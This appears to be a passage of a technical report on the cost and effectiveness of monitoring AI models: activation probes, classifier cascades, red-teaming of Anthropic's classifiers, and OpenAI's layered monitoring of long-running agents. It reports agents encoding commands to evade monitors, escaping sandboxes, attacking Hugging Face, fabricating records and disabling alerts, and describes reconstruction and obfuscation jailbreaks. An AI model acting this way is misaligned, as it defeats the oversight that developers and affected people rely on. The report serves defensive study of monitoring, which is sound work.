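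Yu and colleagues built a system that copies activations into a separate area of the chip's memory, then moves them to the server's main memory in the background. It slowed bulk jobs by 0.4% to 6.8% and live serving by about 6% on average. That 6% slowdown is hundreds of thousands of times larger than what a linear probe's arithmetic adds. If activations arrive faster than the connection to main memory can carry them, the server has to pause the model or skip some requests, which reduces coverage.

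A probe that needs only a few activations can avoid most of this overhead. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports that a linear probe reading every layer at the last token of the prompt added 0.35 to 0.69 milliseconds on six models, an overhead of less than 1%. On the largest, Llama-3.3-70B, the probe did about 1.3 million operations. At the chip speed assumed for the example model, that takes less than a hundredth of a microsecond, so almost all the delay came from fetching the activations and starting the calculation. The probe runs only once per prompt. If it ran for every generated token, the overhead would be about 1% on a model that takes 50 milliseconds per token and 8% on a small one that takes 5 milliseconds. *GateWatch* (2026) describes a way to avoid moving the activations by running many probes inside the serving software as the model computes each layer.

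Labelled data is often the larger expense. A probe needs examples of each kind of harm it should detect, whereas a reviewer model needs only written instructions. Google had cybersecurity experts select and label its short attacks. A language model can write examples more cheaply, as in the Anthropic and high-stakes studies, but someone still has to decide in advance what to look for. McKenzie and colleagues warn that probes will have blind spots where developers overlook a risk. Real examples of misbehaviour by the model itself are especially hard to find, and developers may never have seen any.

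Probes also depend on the exact model they were trained on. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes for four tasks on two small open models, changed the models in twelve ways and retested the probes without retraining them. Rounding a model's parameters to save memory lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1% to 3% of cases, but training the model further lowered it that much in 43% to 54% of cases. Probes for private information were the most fragile, and those that distinguished unsafe requests from harmless ones that looked unsafe were the most stable.

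The information was usually still in the activations, but in a different form. Duan could repair every damaged probe he selected for this test by realigning the new activations with the old ones, without any new labels. That makes updates cheaper to handle, though the developer still has to check the probes after each one. Moving probes to a completely new model is harder, because its activations may have no simple relation to the old model's. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) explores describing each activation by how it relates to the activations for a fixed set of reference prompts, so that the same probe might work on several models. Without such a method, the developer can reuse the labelled transcripts but has to run them through the new model, retrain the probes and choose new thresholds. The computing cost is small, so most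 of the expense is staff time for testing.

Only whoever runs the model can read its activations. A company that uses a closed model over the internet receives text, so it can add its own classifier but has to rely on the provider for probes of that model. It could instead run the text through an open model and probe that model's activations, but it would then pay for a full forward pass, as with any separate classifier. An outside auditor also relies on the provider for probes, and a developer whose model runs on another company's servers can use probes only if that company's serving software supports them.

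## How do staged checks lower the bill, and what do they miss?

A probe adds almost nothing to the bill but makes more mistakes than a large classifier. A developer can get much of the benefit of both by running the probe on all traffic and the classifier only on what the probe flags. This is a cascade, a series of checks in which cheap ones select the inputs for expensive ones. OpenAI, for example, uses small classifiers to pick out text for Safety Reasoner.

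### The cost formula

The overhead of a cascade is

total = c₁ + f₁ × c₂ + f₁ × f₂ × c₃ + …

Each c is the overhead a stage would have if it checked all the traffic. f₁ is the share of traffic that the first stage flags, and f₂ is the share of that flagged traffic that the second stage also flags. Cunningham and colleagues used the two-stage version in their bioweapons study and counted only harmless prompts in f₁, because they assumed harmful ones make up a negligible share of real traffic.

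Suppose, hypothetically, that a probe adds 0.1% to the cost of running the main model and flags 5% of traffic for a classifier, which would add 25% if it ran on all traffic. Together they add 0.1% + 5% × 25% = 1.35%, about an eighteenth of the cost of running the classifier on everything. If the classifier flags 2% of what it checks, and a reviewer model as large as the main model then checks those cases, the reviewer adds only another 0.1%.

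The classifier accounts for most of the 1.35%, so flagging less saves more than making the probe cheaper. Halving the flagged share lowers the total to about 0.7%, while a free probe would lower it only to 1.25%. If the first stage is itself a language model, making that stage cheaper saves more. A model one third the size of the classifier adds 8.3%, which brings the total to 9.6%.

The developer has to measure the flagged share in tokens. If flagged conversations are four times as long as average, 5% of conversations contain 20% of the text, and the total in the example rises to 5.1%.

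Cunningham and colleagues tried several first stages in front of a classifier as large as the main model. A moving-average probe and a retrained layer each cut the cost more than tenfold without a significant loss of accuracy. The probe was better when the whole cascade had to cost less than 5% as much as the full-size classifier.

### Cases that never reach the second stage

The classifier runs only on conversations that the probe flags, so it can't catch a harmful one that the probe has cleared. If the two make independent errors, the cascade's recall is the product of theirs. A probe with 95% recall and a classifier with 90% recall would then catch 85.5% of harmful cases. A better classifier can't recover the 5% that the probe misses, and the developer won't learn about those cases without another check, such as reviewing a random sample of the cleared traffic.

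False positive rates multiply in the same way, which is an advantage. If the probe flags 5% of harmless conversations and the classifier would flag 1%, both flag only 0.05%, or 500 in a million, when their errors are independent. If the classifier instead makes its mistakes on the same conversations as the probe, all 10,000 of its false positives remain. Recall can only range from 85% to 90%, so the main drawback of using two similar stages is more false alarms.

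*Agentic Security* (2026), an analysis of language-model tools for security testing, describes how two stages that use the same model family and differ only in their prompts tend to fail on the same inputs. In the extreme case, the second stage confirms everything the first one flagged, so it adds delay without any benefit.

A cascade can be slightly more accurate than its best stage when the stages make different errors. Cunningham and colleagues sometimes saw this, probably because the first stage removed more of the large classifier's false positives than of its true positives. But they tested on a fixed set of prompts. A real attacker can look for prompts that reliably fool the weaker first stage, and those prompts never reach the large classifier.

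A first stage can also be much worse at detecting unfamiliar attacks than familiar ones. *Escalate or Close* (2026) tested this on requests to web servers, with a first stage that forwarded the most suspicious 20% to a stronger model. The stronger model alone flagged 99% of one type of attack that was missing from the training data. The cascade flagged 79% with a small language model as its first stage, and 19% with a simpler model based on short sequences of text. With a first stage of fixed rules, which needed no attack data, the cascade flagged at least 89% of every attack type in this test, but only 29% of a set of recent attacks that bypass a login. The rules had given 80% of those recent attacks a score of zero.

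Sometimes the first stage misses too much for routine use. *WebOverlay* (2026) describes a cascade for finding pop-ups that cover a web page, a task where nobody is trying to evade detection. When the cheap first stage halved the main model's traffic, it also discarded about a third of the pop-ups. The paper recommends running the main model on everything and using the cascade only at peak load.

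A developer could raise recall by flagging a conversation when either stage flags it, but the second stage would then have to read everything the first one cleared. In the invented example, this would catch 99.5% of harmful cases if errors are independent, at an overhead of about 24% instead of 1.35%. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) describes an earlier implementation that combined the detections of the high-overhead design with the overhead of the other, which no real system could have achieved.

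OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* (2025), the safety report for a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and run code, gives recall figures for a cascade in use. A topic classifier checks all of the agent's traffic and catches 96% of the text about biology. A reasoning model then checks that text for dangerous assistance, and it caught 83.8% of the dangerous cases in a test. Multiplying the two rates gives an estimate of 80% for the whole cascade. The true figure could well be higher, because the test consisted of hard cases, including jailbreaks that had fooled an earlier version, and because dangerous text may be easier to recognise as biology than the average text on the subject.

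### Constitutional Classifiers++

The most detailed public account of a production cascade is *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which Cunningham, Wei and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026. Their first change, the exchange classifier, was a response to two kinds of attack on Anthropic's original pair of classifiers.

In a reconstruction attack, the attacker splits a forbidden question into harmless-looking pieces, for example by hiding a few words in each of several functions in a computer program. The model then puts the question back together and answers it. In an obfuscation attack, the attacker gets the model to disguise its answer, for example with code words like "food flavorings". Both make the model less useful to the attacker. In two such attacks, Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, fell from 74% to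 49% in one and 32% in the other. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues concluded that attackers could probably find versions that reduce the model's performance less.

The answer and the prompt together show what the code words stand for, and they let the exchange classifier recognise a split question once the model starts to reassemble it. The researchers used a cascade to offset the 50% increase in compute.

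The first version of the cascade used two language models. The first stage was an internal model that cost about a third as much as the second, a classifier trained from Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers set the first stage's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks, so it passed about 10% of all traffic to the second stage.

The cascade cost 5.4 times less than the exchange classifier. The newer Haiku model and better software account for a threefold saving, and staging accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.8. The first stage had to read everything and made up about 77% of the cascade's cost, so the obvious next step was to replace it with a probe.

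### Adding the probe

The researchers' probe reads activations from every layer of the main model, and it did worse with fewer layers. It has to score an answer while the model is still writing it, but the training labels apply only to whole conversations. Harmful and harmless answers often begin the same way, so ordinary training would push the probe towards an uncertain score for both. The researchers instead gave the most weight in training to the tokens that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens at a time so that a single odd token couldn't trigger it.

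On about 7,000 conversations from earlier red-teaming, the probe stopped more attacks than the small first-stage model and almost as many as the Haiku 4.5 classifier, but it was more likely to flag harmless science questions. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier worked better than using either alone, and better than combining the two language models. The probe's scores were also less closely correlated with the Haiku classifier's than the small model's were, which suggests that the probe picks up different signs of harm.

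In the final system, the probe follows every conversation and escalates about 5.5% of traffic to the Haiku classifier. The decision then depends on both:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

These are the raw scores, before the function σ converts them to values between 0 and 1. The final score depends on both, so the classifier can't simply override the probe. If the probe gives 4 and the classifier gives −2, the final score is 1.3, which still leans towards harm.

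The table compares the four systems. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail of an unrestricted model's answers.

| System | Compute (original pair = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities found | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pair | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
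| Cascade of two language models | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

### What each saving is measured against

The 40-fold saving in the paper's abstract is relative to the exchange classifier, the most expensive of the four. The final system is about 8 times cheaper than the cascade of two language models and 29 times cheaper than the original pair. The paper also reports a 100-fold saving, but this comes from the stored attack data and is relative to the Haiku 4.5 classifier reading everything.

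Staging accounts for only part of the 40-fold reduction. The newer classifier cuts the exchange classifier's 150 to 50, a threefold reduction. By the cascade formula, running the newer classifier on 5.5% of traffic should lower that to about 2.8, but the reported figure is 3.5. The difference could come from the compute the probe itself uses, or from flagged conversations being longer than average. A developer who already has an efficient classifier should therefore expect staging to reduce compute about 14-fold.

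None of these ratios measures the overhead on the main model. Anthropic compares its estimate of roughly 1% with the 23.7% that Sharma and colleagues reported, but the figures are for different main models, so their ratio isn't reliable.

The size of the drop in refusals also depends on the baseline. The researchers ran the final system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's production traffic throughout December 2025 as a shadow deployment, a trial alongside the live service. It flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. Anthropic calls this an 87% drop, measured against the 0.38% in Sharma and colleagues' paper. The researchers' own version of the original pair refused 0.073%, which makes the drop about a third. The final system refused more than the exchange classifier or the earlier cascade. The systems ran at different times and guarded different models, so differences in traffic may explain some of this.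 The paper also doesn't separate wrongly refused queries from harmful ones, so the false positive rate is probably slightly below 0.05%.

### How much the red-teaming shows

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system, for rewards of up to $35,000. They found one serious vulnerability, which took 30 hours to develop, and no universal jailbreak that answered all eight questions.

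That is the lowest rate of the four systems, but it is based on only one serious vulnerability. At the original pair's rate, testers would have found between three and four on average in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The tests also differed. After testing the exchange classifier, the researchers replaced half of the questions and changed the rewards. They also gave later testers sample questions with the grading criteria, which should have made attacks easier.

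The results are good evidence that a large cut in compute didn't cause a large loss of robustness, but weaker evidence that the final system is the most robust. A paid programme can also miss what more determined attackers would find. No participant found a universal jailbreak for the cascade of two language models, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

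### Asking the large model only about doubtful cases

Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds for the probe in Google's cascade for detecting cyberattack requests. The system allows a prompt if the probe's score is below the lower threshold, flags it if the score is above the higher one, and sends only the prompts in between to a Gemini model. Because the probe can flag a prompt on its own, it can catch an obvious attack that the Gemini model would have missed.

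When Gemini 2.5 Flash decided about 8% of cases, the cascade had a lower error rate than either Flash or the probe alone. The researchers also report a lower error rate than Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. By the formula, sending Flash 8% of prompts would cost about a twelfth as much as sending it all of them, if those prompts were of average length. Either the two results come from different settings or the prompts sent to Flash were shorter than average. The error bars are wide and overlap for most settings. Sending more cases to the language model eventually made the results worse, and the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro did no better than Flash at any level of spending.

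The width of the doubtful range determines both the cost and the share of attacks missed. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) shows how a poorly chosen range can waste the saving. Its cascade escalated any text that scored within 0.15 of the threshold. For toxic language the threshold was also 0.15, so all text scoring from 0 to 0.30, which was most of it, went to the most expensive stage.

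### When almost every flag is false

Cheap checks still produce false alarms, and rare harms make these hard to avoid. The number of false flags for each true one is

(false positive rate × harmless share) ÷ (recall × harmful share)

If one exchange in 100,000 is harmful and the false positive rate is 0.05%, the system flags about 50 harmless exchanges and at most one harmful one per 100,000. With 80% recall, there are about 62 false flags for each true one.

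People tend to overlook this effect, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of monitors that try to predict misbehaviour, corrects for it by assuming that 8% of cases are harmful, but many risks are rarer than that. If a monitor has 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate, about 61% of its flags are correct when 8% of cases are harmful, but only about one flag in 5,600 is correct when one case in 100,000 is harmful.

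For the hypothetical service with ten million conversations a day, a 0.05% false positive rate means 5,000 false flags a day. Reviewing them at ten minutes each and $50 an hour costs about $42,000 a day.

Monitoring now costs much less in computing than in staff. If each conversation has 1,500 tokens of input and 500 of output, all ten million cost $80,000 a day at Anthropic's prices for Sonnet 5. A classifier with 25% overhead would add $20,000 a day, while the cascade, with 1.35% overhead, adds about $1,100. That saves almost $19,000 a day, but the $42,000 for staff stays the same unless the cascade also lowers the false positive rate, so staff time then limits how much the developer can monitor.

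Not every flag needs human review. Anthropic's system refuses automatically, so a false flag denies the user an answer but takes up no staff time. People need to review flags when the consequences are more serious. OpenAI uses both automated systems and biothreat experts to decide whether to ban users of its agent, and in extreme cases it may notify the police.

Some of the reviewers' work adds little protection. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) found that monitors flag many requests that the model was about to decline anyway. Excluding these from review would save time, although a declined request can still be evidence that a user is dangerous. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) describes the same pressure on reviewers at MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for education and runs 21 automated checks on them. Real failures there had become so rare that a 1% false positive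 rate overwhelmed the analysts, and the company adjusted its checks to report only serious failures.

A developer can also save expensive staff time by having a reviewer model read each flagged conversation before a person does. Even with 100% overhead, a reviewer model that reads 0.05% of traffic costs about $40 a day on the invented service, plus the cost of any reasoning it writes. If it clears 90% of the false flags, 500 remain, which about ten people can handle. If it also wrongly clears 10% of the true flags, staff see 72 harmful conversations a day instead of 80. It may do worse in practice, because a third check is likely to flag harmless conversations that two checks have already flagged.

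Grouping flags by user also reduces the load. OpenAI assumes in its threat model that someone trying to build a biological weapon would have to question the model persistently for weeks or months, which gives a monitor many chances to flag them. A person who made 20 harmful requests would almost certainly get several flags. If false flags were independent, a user with 100 harmless exchanges would have about a 5% chance of getting at least one, but only about a 0.1% chance of getting two or more. The real chance of two or more is higher, because a chemist who asks one harmless question that looks dangerous will probably ask others like it.

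## What does it cost to monitor agents that work for hours?

An agent works in steps. The model writes reasoning and a command, a software tool runs the command, and the model reads the result before deciding what to do next. A job that lasts for hours can produce a transcript of a million tokens, compared with about 20,000 for an average Claude.ai exchange. Agents are also getting better at long jobs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that by October 2026 the company's agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

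Tool output, such as files, search results and error messages, can make up most of a transcript, and a monitor can't safely skip it. For example, the same command could delete a folder the agent created an hour ago, which is routine, or a folder that holds someone else's work, which is serious. The monitor needs the earlier output to distinguish the two cases.

Some misbehaviour also has no single step that looks wrong. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* mentions a case in which a model fabricated replacement records without telling the user. A monitor that saw only the new records would have little reason to suspect them. In another case, a user had told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent disabled security alerts because it thought the instruction covered monitoring notifications. The instruction doesn't make the action safe, but it suggests a misunderstanding rather than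 sabotage, which matters to whoever has to respond.

In July 2026, OpenAI said it had paused internal use of a new long-running model after incidents of misbehaviour and rebuilt its safeguards to cover whole sequences of actions. The new monitoring has to assess what a sequence is leading to as well as whether each action is allowed. To do this, a monitor must keep rereading earlier text, which is the main reason agents cost more to monitor than chats.

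### The cost of rereading

Suppose a transcript grows to a million tokens, and a monitor rereads it from the beginning after every 10,000. The first check reads 10,000 tokens, the next reads 20,000, and the hundredth reads the full million. The total is

10,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 10,000 × 5,050 = 50.5 million tokens

If a monitor checks a transcript of L tokens every s tokens, it reads L² ÷ (2s) + L ÷ 2 tokens in total. The first term dominates when there are many checks, so monitoring costs about four times as much if the transcript is twice as long, and about twice as much if the checks are twice as frequent.

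The computation grows a little more slowly than the token count. For a monitor the size of the example model, the hundred checks take about 37 times as many operations as reading the finished transcript once. This is because most of the operations in a text this long go into comparing tokens with earlier ones, and in the shorter texts read by the early checks, each token has fewer earlier tokens to be compared with.

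To estimate the overhead, suppose the agent takes 200 steps, each adding 5,000 tokens to the transcript, of which the agent writes 500 and tools return 4,500. At Anthropic's prices for Sonnet 5, the agent costs $22.70 to run. Almost $20 of this is for cached text, because the model uses the whole transcript again at every step. The table shows the cost of several ways to monitor this agent, assuming the monitor has the same token prices. These costs exclude the monitor's verdicts and any charge for storing the cache.

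| What the monitor reads | New tokens read | Cached tokens read | Tokens written | Cost | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole transcript every 10,000 tokens, no cache | 50.5 million | 0 | 0 | $101.00 | 445% |
| Whole transcript every 10,000 tokens, with a cache | 1 million | 49.5 million | 0 | $11.90 | 52% |
| Last 50,000 tokens, every 10,000 tokens | 4.9 million | 0 | 0 | $9.80 | 43% |
| New text and a 2,000-token running summary | 1.2 million | 0 | 0.2 million | $4.40 | 19% |
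| New text only | 1 million | 0 | 0 | $2.00 | 9% |
| Whole transcript once, at the end | 1 million | 0 | 0 | $2.00 | 9% |

Having the monitor read everything once at the end costs $2 and gives it all the context, but the agent may have already done the damage by then. The approach in the first row costs $99 more because it lets the monitor detect problems sooner.

The monitor's written reasoning can add a lot to these costs. If the monitor writes 500 tokens at each of the hundred checks, the reasoning adds 50 cents. If it writes 10,000 tokens each time, as a model set to reason at length might, the reasoning adds $10, nearly doubling the cost of the cached version.

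Caching gives the monitor access to the whole text, but it takes up a lot of memory. For each token, the example model stores two lists of numbers per layer, about 4.2 megabytes in total. A million tokens would take 4.2 terabytes, ten times as much as the model's parameters. Many newer models are designed to store several times less. The server also has to keep the cache while the agent waits for a slow tool, or else process the whole transcript again at the next check. If earlier text changes, the stored results for everything after it have to be recomputed.

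A monitor that reads only the new text at each check uses little compute, but it can't connect distant steps. If the agent comes across a password at token 120,000 and uses it at token 600,000, no single check covers both. Including the last 50,000 tokens in each check helps only with steps that are closer together than that. It also saves little compared with caching the whole transcript, because the start of the window moves at every check and the monitor has to process the whole window again.

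A running summary can link distant steps only if it includes them. The monitor has to choose what to record before it is clear which steps will matter, so it may leave out one that looks ordinary, such as the agent opening a settings file that contains a password. Agents also summarise their own work when their context window fills up. Relying on the agent's summary saves the compute needed to write a separate one, but a misbehaving agent could leave out the incriminating steps.

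A developer can also have the monitor reread the transcript each time its length doubles, in which case it reads fewer than 2 million tokens in total. The gaps between checks get longer as the job goes on, though, and the last one covers half the transcript.

### OpenAI's monitoring from March to August 2026

OpenAI has published more about monitoring its own agents than other developers have about theirs, and its system changed a lot during 2026. In March, it was using GPT-5.4 Thinking, then its most powerful model, to monitor the coding agents its staff used. The monitor ran at maximum reasoning effort and had access to everything the agent had seen and done, including its tool calls and chain of thought. It covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic, and more serious cases went to human reviewers within 30 minutes. The behavior it caught included agents encoding commands to get around monitors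 and calling other versions of themselves to bypass restrictions.

A powerful reviewer can understand what a powerful agent is doing, but if both are the same model, it might not report itself if it were working against its developer. OpenAI also had several other models, including older ones, monitor each session. This makes it harder for one model to protect itself, but each additional monitor has to read the session too.

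At that stage, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on internal use of its frontier models and on frontier reinforcement learning runs. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives a score, called a reward, for each attempt, and training adjusts its parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. OpenAI didn't monitor all its training and other work with tools. In July, its agents broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation that had no active misalignment monitor and attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

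In August, OpenAI began requiring monitoring of models at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol during all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools. For GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that it thought might have critical hacking abilities, it required monitoring whenever the model used tools. It began using probes that read the model's activations at every token it wrote and passed suspicious cases to automated investigators, which used more compute. OpenAI estimated that monitoring took roughly 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored, but said the figure varies substantially between training and evaluation workloads.

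The probes require negligible compute, so nearly all of the 20% presumably comes from the later stages. If investigating a stretch of work takes as much compute as producing it, the probes would have to escalate about a fifth of all work to reach 20%. If it takes four times as much, because the investigators reason at length and reread a lot, escalating 5% would be enough. OpenAI hasn't published the breakdown.

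### What the 20% leaves out

The 20% figure applies only to monitored work. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, OpenAI did not disclose what share of its total compute it monitors. Monitoring would add 2% to OpenAI's total inference compute if a tenth of that compute were monitored, and 10% if half were.

The base also excludes training compute that isn't used for inference. A reinforcement learning run uses inference to generate the model's attempts, then more compute to adjust the parameters. If generating attempts takes 70% of a run's compute, a 20% overhead on that part adds 14% to the run's total compute.

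In October, OpenAI's median researcher used agents worth $2,400 a day at the company's public prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. With a 20% overhead, monitoring them would cost $480 and $4,600 a day. These figures are only illustrations, because OpenAI's own costs may differ from its prices, and its 20% estimate was for training and evaluations rather than agents that staff use in their daily work. A spokesperson told The Register, a technology news site, that the 20% reflects internal research and that OpenAI won't pass it on to customers.

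The 20% also excludes delays to research. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its research environments and expanded monitoring. It was also still holding back its largest planned training run when it published the estimate. Monitoring doesn't account for all of these delays, which were partly for security work, but chips that sit idle or do less useful work still cost money.

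An overhead figure also doesn't measure how much misbehaviour the monitoring catches. OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts, but its description of the system doesn't include the detection rates, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report. Without those rates, nobody outside the company can tell whether its monitoring, at 20% overhead, catches more than a system with lower or higher overhead.

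### Four layers by October

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) divides the company's internal monitoring into four layers, numbered 0 to 3. The table summarises them, using details from Diario TI and NDTV Profit, an Indian business news outlet. Codex is OpenAI's coding agent.

| Layer | What starts it | What it examines |
|---|---|---|
| 0: activation probes | The model's ordinary activity, except in frontier reinforcement learning and internal Codex traffic | Patterns in the model's activations |
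| 1: reviewer model | A flag from a probe, or a random draw of 5% of the traffic the probes clear. For frontier reinforcement learning and internal Codex traffic, the end of a turn or a summary of earlier work | Recent conversation, reasoning and tool use |
| 2: investigative agent | A flag from the reviewer | The available transcripts from all of the agent's context windows, plus any evidence it can gather by running code in isolation |
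| 3: automated investigation | A case from a sensitive workload, such as internal Codex use, an evaluation or reinforcement learning | Network logs, other system records and earlier incidents, compared with the transcript |

OpenAI set the probes to catch as much as possible, even if that means more false alarms. It is still testing whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, so it also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the traffic they clear. If the probes consistently miss some kind of misbehaviour, and each case has an independent 5% chance of selection, the reviewer has about an even chance of seeing at least one after 14 cases and a 90% chance after 45. The sample is therefore a reasonable way to find misbehaviour that the probes miss repeatedly, but it will probably miss a serious incident that happens only once. Sampling also sets a minimum cost, because the reviewer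 has to read at least 5% of the traffic however good the probes become.

OpenAI sends frontier reinforcement learning and internal Codex traffic straight to the reviewer, without using the probes first. NDTV Profit gives the reason as "the sensitivity of the probes", which is ambiguous. It may mean that the probes flag so much of this traffic that they would save little compute, or that OpenAI doesn't trust them to catch enough in work where a miss could be especially serious. Either way, OpenAI gives up the cascade's main saving on some of its riskiest work. The August estimate of 20% may not match this arrangement, because the system OpenAI described then started with probes at every token.

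For these two workloads, the reviewer runs whenever the agent finishes a response or summarises earlier work to make room in its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. Agents that work for hours may go a long time without finishing a response, and OpenAI is moving towards reviews at least every 30 minutes.

The reviewer sees the same context that the agent had when it acted, which limits how much it has to reread. Suppose the million-token job takes eight hours and the agent summarises its work each time it reaches 200,000 tokens. A monitor that rereads the full transcript every 30 minutes reads 8.5 million tokens in total, compared with about 2.5 million, plus the summaries, for one that reads only the current context every 30 minutes and just before each summary.

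However, the reviewer may never see two related steps together if they fall in different context windows. The investigative agent can read across the windows and reconstruct what happened, but only after the reviewer has flagged something. A plan spread over several windows could therefore go unnoticed if each part looks innocent and no summary preserves enough of the earlier steps to reveal it.

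OpenAI splits the investigative work between two kinds of agent. Security investigators look for incidents that may need someone to step in, such as an agent breaking out of its isolated environment. Alignment investigators look for behaviour that researchers should study even if it poses no immediate danger. Some of the compute therefore supports research as well as protection. During reinforcement learning, for instance, OpenAI tracks how often its monitors flag the model and uses that rate to help decide whether to continue, change or pause a run.

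### How quickly an alert reaches someone

In August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting concerning activity. By October, high-priority security alerts typically reached its security and training teams within 15 minutes of the initial alert, if paging was on. A security investigator in layer 3 decides whether to alert a person. For workloads that skip layer 3, the investigator in layer 2 can alert staff directly.

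The delay between the agent's action and a person's response can be longer than 15 minutes. If an agent does something harmful just after a review, and the next one is 30 minutes later, staff may not hear about it for 45 minutes, plus the time the automated investigation takes. An agent that writes 50 tokens a second could write 135,000 tokens in 45 minutes. Reviewing every ten minutes would reduce this to 25 minutes and 75,000 tokens, but would require three times as many reviews.

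The system has been faster than this in practice. In September, a model in a training run found a way to reach the internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later.

False alarms limit when OpenAI can page its staff. Only alerts from frontier training can page someone at any hour. Alerts from most other workloads do so only during working hours, and paging is off for internal Codex traffic, according to Diario TI. A monitor can therefore examine every Codex session without anyone responding immediately to what it finds. Some critical alerts already pause the affected work automatically, and OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would do this whenever staff haven't ruled out a critical alert within 30 minutes. This would reduce the need for staff on call, but false alarms not ruled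 out in time would interrupt legitimate work.

Most of this monitoring is asynchronous, meaning the agent carries on while the monitor works. Training doesn't have to wait for an investigation, and a server can process reviews in large, efficient batches. When a monitor flags a training sample, OpenAI keeps the sample in training and leaves its reward unchanged. Lowering the reward might teach the model to hide its misbehaviour instead of stopping it, which OpenAI has seen in earlier research. A monitor that reviews actions afterwards can't prevent the first harmful one, so the developer still needs the isolated environments and blocking safeguards that OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists alongside monitoring.

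### How much of the work the system covers

For models at least as capable as Astra, OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run, every evaluation and every environment in which the model uses tools. It also monitors all internal Codex traffic and most work by models it considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking.

Outside the company, a version of the system monitors tool use by models above OpenAI's critical threshold for hacking ability. It can pause a conversation and notify a business customer's own security team, but it doesn't routinely send cases to OpenAI's staff. It covers requests with tools made through one of OpenAI's programming interfaces, the Responses API, but not another, Chat Completions. OpenAI has also agreed not to retain some customers' data, which can leave the monitor with less context. More compute wouldn't solve either problem, because they come from missing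 software support and privacy agreements.

A cheaper monitor may catch less. OpenAI found that monitors using GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than those using Terra or Luna, two other models in the same family, though part of the difference came from the instructions, which OpenAI had tuned for Sol. In OpenAI's earlier tests, in which various models monitored GPT-5 Thinking, larger and more capable monitors generally did better, and reasoning models improved when they reasoned for longer. The extra reasoning helped more when the monitor could read the agent's chain of thought than when it saw only actions and answers.

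### Paying for a model that is easier to monitor

A developer can also spend compute on the agent instead of the monitor. In tests published in December 2025, OpenAI measured "monitorability", or how well a monitor can predict a property of an agent's behaviour, such as whether the agent cheated on a task.

OpenAI built 13 evaluations with a total of 24 environments. In some, the researchers changed something, such as adding a hint to a question, and checked whether a monitor could tell from the model's reasoning that the change had affected the answer. Others used problems with only a few possible solutions, and the monitor had to identify which one the model had used. In a third group, the researchers could independently verify the outcome, such as whether a model had cheated on a coding task.

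The score combines the monitor's two kinds of error:

score = recall × (1 − false positive rate)

A monitor with 90% recall and a 10% false positive rate scores 0.81. One that flags everything has perfect recall but scores 0, because it also flags every harmless case.

The researchers then trained a family of models with increasing depth and width. The largest used roughly 100 times as much compute as the smallest in pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Each model then went through reinforcement learning on the same maths, science and coding tasks. The researchers ran every model at several levels of reasoning effort and compared the monitorability of equally capable models. They measured capability as the average pass rate on GPQA Diamond (science), AIME 2025 (maths) and Codeforces (programming).

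A smaller model that reasoned for longer could match a larger one run at low reasoning effort and be easier to monitor. The larger model does more computation for each token, so it can work out more of the answer in its activations. The smaller model has to do more of its reasoning in text, which a monitor can read.

This takes extra inference compute, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". OpenAI also uses the term for a small loss of capability. With more compute, a developer can get a slightly more capable system by having the large model reason for longer, or a more monitorable one by switching to a smaller model that reasons for much longer.

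The tax depends on how much more the smaller model has to write. Suppose a large model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning, and a model a tenth the size needs 20,000 to do as well. By the 2N rule, the smaller model uses twice as much computation. It may also take longer to finish, and OpenAI didn't include that delay in its comparison.

The monitor then has 20 times as much reasoning to read. If the monitor is as large as the large model and reads everything, its computation also rises 20-fold. Total computation for the agent and monitor rises 11-fold, from the equivalent of 2,000 large-model tokens to 22,000, and the monitor accounts for almost all of the increase. With a staged system that sends only 5% of the text to the large monitor, the total rises less than threefold, from 1,050 to 3,000. A developer willing to accept the monitorability tax therefore has a strong reason to use a first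 stage that needs little computation.

These results come from one training run per model, and the medium-sized model didn't fit the trend well, possibly by chance. The capability tests were also similar to the tasks the models had trained on. A small model might have more trouble keeping up on unfamiliar work, which would raise the tax.

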